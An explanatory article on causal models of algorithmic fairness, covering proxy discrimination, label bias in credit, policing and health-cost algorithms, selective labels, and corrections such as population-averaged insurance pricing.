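# Causal models of protected attributes and proxy variables in fair prediction

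## Protected attributes, proxies and causal models

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to predict behavior, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a prisoner will reoffend. Anti-discrimination law forbids them to base decisions on race, sex and certain other characteristics. Removing such a characteristic from a model's inputs does not remove its influence, because other inputs can carry the same information. Causal models use equations to describe how variables influence each other. Researchers can use them to trace a characteristic's influence and ask which parts of it a fair prediction should exclude.

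Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will default on a loan. Housing in its city is segregated, so an applicant's race affects which neighbourhood she lives in. The neighbourhood affects her credit file, since people who grow up where missed bills are common tend to miss more of them. The bank trains a model on the neighbourhoods and credit files of past borrowers and leaves race out. Applicants of one race still get worse scores on average, partly because race affects the neighbourhoods and credit files that the model uses.

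The *protected attribute*, A, is a characteristic on which the decision should not depend, in this example race. For credit in the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights. The *features*, X, are the model's inputs, here neighbourhood and credit file. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome from which the model learns, here whether each past borrower defaulted. The *prediction*, Ŷ, is the model's estimate of that outcome for a new applicant. Neighbourhood is a *proxy*, P, because it carries information about race and can stand in for it in the prediction.

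Real credit scores use less information than the bank's model, since scoring algorithms are not allowed to take race, income, location or age as inputs. Average scores still differ by race. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and found an average score in 2020 of 719 for White and 621 for Black Americans. The score did not overstate the risk of Black borrowers, since among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black and 47 percent of White individuals fell delinquent in the next four years.

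The same study supports the link from place to credit file by comparing children whose families moved at different ages. Each extra year in a place whose residents were one percentage point less likely to fall delinquent lowered a child's own adult delinquency by 0.02 points. Bakker and colleagues infer that childhood exposure explains at least 52 percent of the differences across hometowns. They call their evidence on the differences between races suggestive. So there is good support for the claim that place shapes credit files, but less for the claim that it produces the racial gap.

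### What writers mean by proxy discrimination

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people define it differently. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) sorts the definitions by the relationships they require between the proxy, the protected attribute and the prediction. Some definitions require statistical dependence, some a causal effect and some intention.

On the statistical reading, P is a proxy for A if one can predict A from P. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is then a statement about where people live, and it could be true even if no lender had ever built a model. Tschantz calls this relationship capacity, which comes in degrees, and worries that almost any interesting variable has some of it. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, yet it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia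 is using a proxy for race. Capacity also varies with the population, so a feature may predict race in Atlanta but not in the rest of Georgia.

VantageScore reported that its credit score showed no racial bias, after using zip codes to guess people's race. Bakker and colleagues studied the same score using each individual's recorded race and found that delinquency rates differed between racial groups at the same score. They traced most of the disagreement between the two results to the zip-code guesses.

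The causal reading adds that the model must use P. On this reading, "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a claim about the model, and one can check it by changing the zip code and seeing whether the score changes. A narrower version, which Tschantz takes from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, also requires that P be useful at least partly because it tracks the protected group. In the pure case, P gives the bank no further information about default once the bank knows A.

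Neighbourhood would probably fail that narrower test. Bakker and colleagues found that, among White Americans from families at the 25th percentile of income, those who grew up in Brooklyn had an average score of 719, compared with 629 for those from Indianapolis. Place predicts repayment within a single race, so it gives a lender information beyond race, though it unavoidably gives some information about race as well.

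On the third reading, proxy discrimination depends on purpose. A bank discriminates by proxy if it chooses a neighbourhood boundary to keep out the people who live behind it. Tschantz notes that a lender may intend a disparity and fail to produce one, or produce one by accident.

US credit law adopted the third reading in 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its consequences alone. The CFPB rule, published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removes the test and covers neutral criteria only when they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic. Lenders may still test their models for proxies and monitor outcomes by group for their own purposes, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation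 B Overhaul*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in October to stop the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule does not affect other statutes. The Supreme Court has accepted claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act since 2015, so mortgage lenders still have to consider the effects of their policies.

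Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct and that the phrase covers a cluster of related concerns. The sense used here is causal. A proxy is any variable that carries information about the protected attribute A and can stand in for it. Proxy discrimination occurs when a model's use of such a variable makes its predictions depend on A. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even when the variable also predicts the outcome for reasons unrelated to A. The dependence may or may not be wrongful. A lender, for example, may be able to defend a criterion as a business necessity, meaning that the task requires it.

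### The loan example as a structural causal model

A causal definition of fairness needs a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in building one from three sets: background variables U, which nothing in the model causes; observed variables V; and functions F, one for each observed variable, which compute its value from its direct causes and its background variables. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) adds a probability distribution over U, so that each person in the population is one draw from that distribution.

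In the loan example, let A be 1 for members of the group that segregation confines to poorer neighbourhoods and 0 for everyone else. Four equations define the rest of the model, with arbitrary coefficients that keep the arithmetic short.

| Variable | Equation |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood disadvantage | P = A + U_P |
| Payment trouble in the credit file | M = P + U_M |
| Default | Y = 1 if M + U_Y > 4, otherwise Y = 0 |
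| Predicted risk | Ŷ = P + M |

U_P covers everything besides race that determines where a person lives. U_M and U_Y play the same role for the credit file and default. We assume the background factors are independent of one another and of A. The equations run in only one direction, so changing P changes M, but changing M does not change P.

The *causal graph* of this model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no cycles. It consists of the chain A → P → M → Y, plus the arrows P → Ŷ and M → Ŷ for the bank's model. The graph leaves out the coefficients and the form of the functions. An arrow only allows for a direct influence, while a missing arrow rules one out, so the assumptions are in the missing arrows, as Plečko and Bareinboim point out. The loan graph has no arrow from A to M, which amounts to the strong assumption that race affects the credit file only through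 neighbourhood.

P and M are *mediators*, because they lie on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. A *confounder*, Z, is associated with the attribute without being an effect of it, and also affects the outcome. Age is a plausible example. Race doesn't determine a person's age, but racial groups can differ in average age because of demographic history, and younger borrowers may have more trouble making payments.

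Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a variable, such as neighbourhood, is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, while Kusner and colleagues, in an example about policing, treat location as an effect of race because of historically segregated housing. A racial gap that runs through neighbourhood is part of the effect of race only if neighbourhood is a mediator rather than a confounder. The data alone will not settle which it is. For a city with a history of segregation, it seems better to treat neighbourhood as a mediator, as the loan model does.

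### Open and blocked paths

A *path* is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path transmits an association depends on which variables the analyst conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of it.

In the chain A → P → M, race (A) and credit file (M) are associated in the population as a whole. The association disappears among people from equally disadvantaged neighbourhoods, because neighbourhood disadvantage (P) is the only connection between the two. Conditioning on P *blocks* the path. Conditioning on a common cause has the same effect. If demographic history shapes both race and age in the population, and age affects the credit file, then race and credit file are also associated along that path, unless the analyst compares people of the same age.

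By contrast, a *collider*, a variable on the path with two arrows pointing into it, blocks the path until someone conditions on it. Suppose that loan officers used to approve applicants based on income but held one racial group to a stricter standard. Approval is then a collider (race → approval ← income). Even if race and income were unrelated among all applicants, they would be related among the approved ones, because members of the disfavoured group needed higher incomes to be approved. A bank that trains its model only on people who received loans has conditioned on approval, perhaps without noticing.

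In general, a path is blocked if the analyst conditions on a non-collider along it, or if it contains a collider and she conditions on neither that collider nor any of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent given the variables she conditions on.

A causal graph can be partly tested against data. The loan graph implies that race and credit file are unrelated within a neighbourhood, but this is false at the county level. White people who grew up in Norfolk, Massachusetts, and in DuPage, Illinois, have similar repayment rates, while Bakker and colleagues report that the rate for Black people is 32 points higher in Norfolk. Black and White rates therefore cannot match in both counties. Perhaps the street matters rather than the county. Or perhaps race affects the credit file by some other route, such as family finances, and the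 graph needs an arrow from A to M. Controlling for a parent's credit score alone accounts for about a third of the racial gap in repayment, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### Interventions

An *intervention*, written do(P = p), replaces the equation for P with the constant p and leaves the other equations unchanged, so P no longer depends on its causes. Conditioning on P = p instead selects the people who already have that value. For example, learning that someone lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raises the probability that A = 1, but moving someone there does not change her race. P(A = 1 | P = p) therefore generally differs from P(A = 1), whereas P(A = 1 | do(P = p)) equals P(A = 1).

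Tschantz illustrates the difference with parole. The reconviction rate among prisoners whom a model predicts to be safe is a conditional probability, and it measures the model's accuracy. The reconviction rate that would follow if the authorities overrode the model and marked every prisoner as safe is an interventional probability, which cannot be inferred from the conditional one.

Interventions also show that "the model uses neighbourhood" can mean two things. If P rises by one while the credit file is held fixed, the predicted risk Ŷ = P + M rises by one. If do(P = p) sets P one unit higher and the credit file is allowed to respond, Ŷ rises by two, because M goes up as well. The two measures can even disagree about whether neighbourhood has any effect. If the bank used M − P as its score, neighbourhood would matter with the credit file held fixed, but its total effect would be zero, since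 M − P is just U_M. Among the definitions that Tschantz reviews, the one from Kilbertus and colleagues clears a model when the effects cancel out in this way, while the one from Datta and colleagues still counts the influence.

One can write the intervention do(A = 1) in the same way. In the loan model, it raises average predicted risk by two compared with do(A = 0). The observed difference between the groups is also two, because the effect of race on the score is the only connection between them. If age is added as a confounder, the two differences are no longer equal, because the observed one also includes age's contribution. The effect is easy to calculate, but scholars dispute whether "changing a person's race" describes anything definite in the world.

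### Counterfactuals in three steps

An intervention describes what would happen to a population, whereas a *counterfactual* describes what would have happened to one person about whom something is already known. An example is the score an applicant would have received if her race had been different. Kusner and colleagues set out the standard computation, whose steps are called abduction, action and prediction.

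Take an applicant with A = 1, P = 2 and M = 5, whose predicted risk is 7.

1. Infer her background factors from what is known about her. Since P = A + U_P, her U_P is 1, and since M = P + U_M, her U_M is 3.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and keep the background factors.
3. Recompute everything downstream. P becomes 1, M becomes 4 and the predicted risk becomes 5.

The applicant's race accounts for two points of her score, although the bank's formula contains no term for race. Changing only the entry for race on her application would not have changed the score. The computation also changes her neighbourhood and credit file, because they are effects of race in the model.

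The first step rarely gives such exact answers. If a past borrower with the same values did default, we can infer only that her U_Y exceeds −1. With A set to 0, her M would be 4, and she would default only if U_Y exceeded 0. If U_Y is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the probability that she would have defaulted anyway is two thirds. In general, abduction yields a probability distribution over the background factors, so the counterfactual is uncertain too.

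The answer also depends on equations that no one observes. Suppose that U_P is symmetric around zero, and change the neighbourhood equation for the group with A = 1 from P = 1 + U_P to P = 1 − U_P. Both versions produce the same distribution of neighbourhoods in each group, and even an experiment that assigned race at random could not distinguish them. Yet under the second version the applicant's U_P is −1, so with A = 0 her P would be −1, her M would be 2 and her predicted risk would be 1 instead of 5. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never determine counterfactual distributions. Determining them therefore requires assumptions about the mechanism, and in the loan example whether race raised the applicant's predicted risk by two points or six depends on those assumptions.

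### Statistical fairness criteria

Much of the literature on fair prediction does without causal models and defines fairness from the inputs and outputs alone. Three criteria recur.

*Unawareness* requires that a model not use the protected attribute A as an input, so Ŷ = h(X), where X does not include A. The bank's model satisfies unawareness, but race still affects its predictions through P and M.

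*Demographic parity* requires that the prediction be statistically independent of the attribute:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = 1) for every value ŷ.

The bank's model violates it, since average predicted risk differs by two points between the groups.

*Equalized odds* requires the same independence among people with the same recorded label:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = 1, Y = y) for every ŷ and y.

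Kusner and colleagues use equality of opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that imposes the condition only for Y = 1. The bank's model will in general violate equalized odds too. The path A → P → Ŷ does not pass through Y, so comparing defaulters only with defaulters does not block it.

If the rate of a yes-or-no label differs between the groups, a lender's prediction can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it is independent of the label, which makes it useless. The lender also cannot use these criteria to determine where a disparity comes from, because they depend only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, and different causal graphs can produce the same distribution.

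## How past prejudice enters training data

Suppose a hospital's records mark 18 percent of one group and 12 percent of another as needing extra care. The groups may differ by that much. Or they may be equally sick, but the records miss more of the sick people in one group. Or the records may cover different kinds of people from each group. A model trained on the records learns the same gap in every case, but the remedy depends on how the gap arose.

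Let Y* be the quantity the label should record, such as whether a patient needs care, and let Y be what the records contain. Let S be 1 for people whose labels are in the data and 0 for everyone else.

| What prejudice changed | Causal graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world | A → P → M → Y* → Y | Housing discrimination leaves families with less wealth, so they default more often |
| The record | Y* → Y ← A | Police arrest a larger share of the offenders in one group |
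| Who is in the data | A → S ← income → Y*, with labels only where S = 1 | A lender approves only the richest applicants from one group |

In each of the three graphs, prejudice creates an arrow out of A, though not necessarily the prejudice of whoever trains the model. A single dataset can combine all three.

### Prejudice changed the world

Redlining is the standard American example. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red. Black residents overwhelmingly lived in the red areas. In the causal chain, race affects neighbourhood, neighbourhood affects the chance of getting a mortgage, mortgages affect wealth, and wealth affects the risk of default, since a family with savings can keep up its payments after losing a job.

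The economists Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared neighbourhoods on either side of the old map boundaries and found that a lower grade reduced home ownership and house values and increased racial segregation in later decades. Price Fishback and colleagues estimate that the map-makers' own bias explains at most a fifth of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded areas, because earlier discrimination had already pushed those households into distressed neighbourhoods. The two findings are compatible, since the maps may have deepened an existing disadvantage. Either way, discrimination affected where people lived before any lender collected data on them.

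Kusner and colleagues model a similar chain, in which race affects loan default through employment. Whether an applicant gets a job depends on her qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. A prejudiced employer hires a qualified applicant if A = 0 but rejects her if A = 1, and without the job she is more likely to default. If she does default, the bank records it correctly, so Y equals Y*, even though prejudice helped cause the default.

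Fairness criteria that take the label as given miss the effects of past prejudice on that label. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a lender who approves the same share of reliable payers among disabled and non-disabled applicants. The lender satisfies equality of opportunity, but the criterion leaves out some disabled applicants who would have been reliable payers if employers had not discriminated against them.

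More data would only make the estimate of the true difference more precise, and a better label wouldn't help because the label is already accurate. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate what repayment would have been without the discrimination. That estimate is a counterfactual, so it depends on equations that nobody can observe. Whether a lender may use the real difference anyway depends on which causal paths are legitimate.

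### Prejudice changed the record

*Label bias* is a group-dependent difference between Y and Y*. For a yes-or-no label, one form of it is

P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, A = 0) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, A = 1).

Many papers call the recorded label a "proxy" for the true outcome. Here the word keeps its earlier sense.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need care. The hospital records that need for 90 percent of these people in one group and 60 percent in the other, and it never records a need that does not exist.

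| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care (Y* = 1) | 200 | 200 |
| People recorded as needing care (Y = 1) | 180 | 120 |
| Label rate | 18% | 12% |
| Needy people whom a perfect predictor of Y misses | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |

A model that reproduces the label perfectly satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it selects everyone with Y = 1 and nobody with Y = 0. An auditor who compared its predictions with the records would find no errors, even though the model misses four times as many needy people in one group as in the other.

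The model violates demographic parity because it selects 18 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other. But the violation would be the same size if the records were perfect and true need were 18 and 12 percent. The auditor cannot tell these cases apart using only A, Y and Ŷ, however many patients she has data on, so she also needs some information about Y*.

Adding more people from the disadvantaged group may make a model less fair if their labels are biased. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the share of positive cases the model detects in each group. Removing the disadvantaged group from training significantly widened this gap in only two of eight comparisons.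 Changing labels widened it far more. In a census dataset on income, relabelling 20 percent of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55.

In six of the eight comparisons with 20 percent of the labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, so the result is stronger evidence that extra data doesn't help than that it does harm. The "undamaged" data may also contain label bias; one of the datasets, for example, concerns recidivism.

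### Arrests as a record of crime

In Kusner and colleagues' "High Crime Regions" scenario, a city wants to predict crime by neighbourhood to decide where to send police. Its analyst combines a register of residents with police records and labels residents Y = 1 if they have a criminal arrest record. Neighbourhood (P) again depends on race (A), and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. The graph is A → P → Y, and background factors U, such as policing practices and economic conditions, affect both P and Y.

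In this scenario, people of every race are equally likely to break the law, so the racial gap in the label comes entirely from enforcement. Some residents with Y = 0 broke the law without getting caught. If the city sends more police to the neighbourhoods with the highest predictions, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to confirm the model.

Equal offending is an assumption of the scenario, but there is independent evidence that enforcement varies. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite two examples. In Seattle, Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than White people who did, because police were concentrated in certain areas. The rates were calculated using estimates, from surveys and field observation, of who was delivering drugs. Another study used mobile phone movement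 to measure speeding and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets.

Some evaluators of risk scores use only arrests for violent crime, assuming these track offending more closely. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that arrest rates for violent crime also vary widely across places and types of offence. Using only these arrests may therefore reduce the mismatch between arrests and offending without removing it.

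Researchers can try to correct for unequal enforcement by dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate, the share of crimes that lead to arrest. If police make 30 arrests in each of two groups, but the arrest rate is 30 percent in one and 20 percent in the other, the groups committed about 100 and 150 crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) applies this method to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, taking the arrest rates from national surveys. It does this to compare people with similar offending, since people with similar arrest histories may have offended at quite different rates. The correction depends on the accuracy of the survey estimates, and national rates may not fit one county.

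Giving a model more information about each person can worsen its predictions of the truth when the error in the label is systematic. If the error is independent random noise, extra inputs do not worsen the average prediction of the truth, given enough data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrate the problem by simulating people whose past arrests depend on both their past behaviour and their neighbourhood's policing. Adding neighbourhood to the model improved its predictions of future arrests, but worsened its predictions of future behaviour if neighbourhood itself had little effect on behaviour.

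Past arrests are a collider because they depend on both policing and past offending (policing → past arrests ← past offending). Suppose police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has two arrests, the person from the more heavily policed one has probably committed about four offences and the other about eight. A model trained on arrests will still give the first person the higher risk, because police are more likely to arrest her again.

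Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, when predictions are linear in a feature, omitting it improves the prediction of Y* if the feature correlates with Y and Y* in opposite directions, given the other inputs. An analyst can compute the correlation with Y from her data but not the one with Y*, because nobody has a complete record of crime. When they applied this to 25,918 felony cases from a US county, they had to simulate the offending, and whether including neighbourhood improved the predictions depended on how they assumed it was related to crime.

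A better label would fix the arrest problem in principle, but true offending may be impossible to observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts this with health need, which hospitals could measure but often don't because of practical barriers. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend that researchers who can measure the true outcome for even a small sample use those measurements to check which features improve the predictions.

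### Health costs as a record of need

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. In the 2010s, health systems used commercial algorithms to select patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, obtained the inputs, label and scores of one such algorithm. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified Optum as its maker. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The label was total medical spending in the following year.

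The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme, while doctors reviewed those above the 55th. The test was whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy:

E[H | Ŷ, White] = E[H | Ŷ, Black],

where H is a measure of health in the year for which the algorithm predicted costs.

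Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. These counts may miss more illness in people who see doctors less often, but blood pressure and laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

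The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so accurate cost predictions understated how sick they were relative to White patients. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder to reach care, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors reduced its use. The evidence for the spending gap is stronger than the evidence for how much each cause contributed.

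To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk patients | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
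| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. But it also made the selection of expensive patients less accurate, which matters if the programme aims to save money.

A separate simulation produced the more famous result that the Black share of patients above the cut-off would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The increase measures the disparity under that standard, not the change to expect from a new label.

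The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described this as a first step before a wider roll-out. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

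Later work has supported the diagnosis, though partly with the same data. Obermeyer's team released a synthetic version of its data, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used to test a model that kept the cost label but left demographic variables and past spending out of the inputs. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs identified more high-need patients, and more of the patients it selected were Black. An analyst who has only a biased label can therefore sometimes get better results by choosing the inputs carefully. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a way to choose among candidate labels and applies it to 1,024 patients from the claims data, which suggests an audit need not be large.

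*Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* reports that in 2024, outreach programmes for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, still typically used models trained to predict high costs. Spending also determines payments to private Medicare plans for older Americans. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes research finding that the payment formulas often provide less money for Black and Hispanic members than their care requires. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* proposes setting fairer spending targets and training the formulas to meet them, which amounts to correcting the label.

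Prejudice can also distort how a feature is recorded. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk model that uses family medical history, which is under-reported more often for Black participants. Without race, the model underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Leaving out the protected attribute therefore made this model less accurate for the group with the worse records. More complete family histories would have addressed the problem more directly.

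### Prejudice decided who is in the data

A bank can learn whether an applicant repays a loan only if it approves the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also arises in courts, since a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have offended if released.

Suppose that half the loan applicants in each group have high incomes and half have low incomes. In both groups, 5 percent of high-income and 20 percent of low-income applicants would default if given a loan, so each group's true default rate is 12.5 percent. Prejudiced loan officers approve everyone in the favoured group (A = 0) but only high-income applicants in the other (A = 1). The bank can record defaults only for approved applicants, so its data show a default rate of 12.5 percent for the favoured group and 5 percent for the disfavoured group, which makes the disfavoured group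 look safer than it is.

If the bank trains a model without income, the model will associate low risk with neighbourhoods where the disfavoured group lives. In the extreme case where neighbourhood identifies the group exactly, the model predicts a 5 percent risk for low-income applicants who would default 20 percent of the time. A bank that relies on it will give some of them loans they cannot repay.

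Including income blocks the path A → S ← income → Y*, even though the bank has conditioned on the collider S. But the bank has no low-income borrowers with A = 1, so it must assume that such applicants would behave like low-income borrowers with A = 0. This assumption is true in the example but may be false elsewhere. Including income would also not be enough if the loan officers had relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews. The approved members of the disfavoured group would then be unusually reliable in ways that the data do not show.

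In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues removed members of the disadvantaged group without selecting them by income or reliability, so those who remained were still typical of the group. The results offer little reassurance about data from a prejudiced lender, because the group members who remain in that data are not typical.

The bank needs repayment data on the kinds of people it used to refuse. A more accurate label would not help, because the bank already knows which of its borrowers defaulted. More records from the same loan officers would not help either, because they would still have approved no low-income applicants with A = 1. The bank could get the data by approving a small random sample of these applicants, though this would lead to some extra defaults. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random.

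## How a model trained without the attribute shifts its effect onto proxies

Suppose an employer trains a model to imitate the scores its reviewers gave past job applicants, and the reviewers marked women down. The employer leaves gender out of the inputs, so two identical applications get the same score, whoever sent them. But the model can still learn to penalize features that are more common in women's applications. A short formula gives the size of that penalty.

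### The formula behind the shift

Many models learn by least squares, which means choosing the predictions with the smallest average squared error. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for people with features x is their average label, E[Y | x]. Those people belong to different groups, so their average is a weighted average of the groups' averages:

E[Y | x] = Σ_a E[Y | x, a] P(a | x).

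The term E[Y | x, a] is what a model would predict if it also had A. The weight P(a | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to group a. A model trained without A doesn't calculate these terms, but it predicts as if it had. How much a feature changes the prediction therefore depends partly on who tends to have that feature. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

The shift happens only if A makes a difference to the label among people with the same features, and the features carry information about A. In the loan model, default depends on the credit file and on nothing else connected with race. A least-squares predictor would use the credit file alone and make the same predictions with or without race as an input. Now suppose employers also dismiss workers with A = 1 more readily, which adds an arrow A → Y. Neighbourhood then helps to predict default among people with the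 same credit file because it carries information about race, so a model trained without race will use it.

The better the proxies, the less difference it makes to leave A out. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give the average squared distance between the two sets of predictions as

E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | X, A])²] = E[Var(E[Y | X, A] | X)].

The right-hand side measures how much the prediction would still vary with A once the features are known. If the features identify A exactly, it is zero, and the model without A makes the same predictions as the model with A. This supports Prince and Schwarcz's expectation that proxy discrimination will become a bigger problem as firms collect more data.

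### Two degrees of equal value

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, work through a hiring example. Applicants have a degree in either maths or statistics, and the two are equally useful for the job. Reviewers give 5 points for either degree, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. This is label bias, since everyone deserves a 5. Men make up 80 percent of the maths graduates and 20 percent of the statistics graduates. A least-squares model that sees only the degree learns these scores:

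- Maths: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- Statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The model penalises statistics degrees, although no reviewer did, because the degree is its only information about gender. The penalty also affects men. A man with a statistics degree gets 4.4 from the model, whereas the reviewers would have given him 6. A woman with a maths degree gets 5.6 from the model, up from the reviewers' 4.

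If equal numbers of applicants hold each degree, men average 5.36 and women 4.64, a gap of 0.72 points compared with 2 points in the reviewers' scores. Leaving gender out narrows the gap between the groups, but it also creates an unwarranted penalty on one degree.

Ashurst and colleagues measure this new penalty with path-specific effects. A *path-specific effect*, PSE, is the average change in a variable when A changes along chosen paths only, while everything else responds as if A had stayed at its baseline value. The *path-specific introduced effect* compares the effect on the prediction with the effect on the label:

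PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|.

Changing A from man to woman along A → degree → Ŷ lowers the average prediction by 0.72. The same change along A → degree → Y leaves the reviewers' scores unchanged because the reviewers value the degrees equally. The path-specific introduced effect through the degree is therefore 0.72.

An auditor who looked only at the graph could easily miss this, because a degree is reasonable to consider in hiring and so the path through it looks harmless. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge whether a variable is acting as a harmful proxy, since it shows when a feature carries more of A's effect in the predictions than in the labels.

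Adding a second proxy can widen the gap. Suppose the applications also list a hobby that divides men and women 80 to 20, as the degree does, and that hobby and degree are unrelated within each gender. An applicant with the typically male degree and hobby is then a man with probability 0.94, and the model predicts 5.88 for him. The gap between men and women grows from 0.72 to 1.06, although the hobby has nothing to do with the job.

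This can happen even if the reviewers aren't prejudiced. Suppose they reward coding experience, the job requires it, and more of the men have it. If the model is given degrees but not coding experience, it will again mark down statistics degrees. A woman with a statistics degree who codes well then loses points because other people with her degree don't code well.

### Averaging over the whole population

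Lindholm and colleagues propose a correction for insurance prices. They replace the weights P(a | x) in the formula with the groups' shares of the whole population:

h(x) = Σ_a E[Y | x, a] P(a).

An insurer first trains a model that includes A. For each customer, it then calculates the prediction for every possible value of A and averages the results, using the same weights for everyone. It needs A to train the model, but not to quote a price. In the hiring example, applicants with either degree get a prediction of ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, as they should.

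Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had earlier proposed what Lindholm and colleagues describe as essentially the same procedure. Pope and Sydnor wanted to eliminate proxy effects while keeping useful variables such as zip codes and credit scores. They tried the procedure on data from a US programme that uses statistical predictions to decide which unemployed people to refer to job-search services. Lindholm and colleagues added formal definitions, a causal justification and ways to keep the insurer's total income at the right level.

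In the invented health-insurance data used to illustrate the method, women are 85 percent of the smokers and 30 percent of the non-smokers. The table gives claims per policy.

| | Women | Men | Estimate without gender | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

When the model is trained without gender, smokers pay for 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. Averaging reduces the difference to 0.016, so about 70 percent of the original surcharge for smoking was due to smokers being more likely to be women. Averaging also lowers women's share of total premiums from 47.8 to 45.7 percent, although they account for 53.6 percent of the claims.

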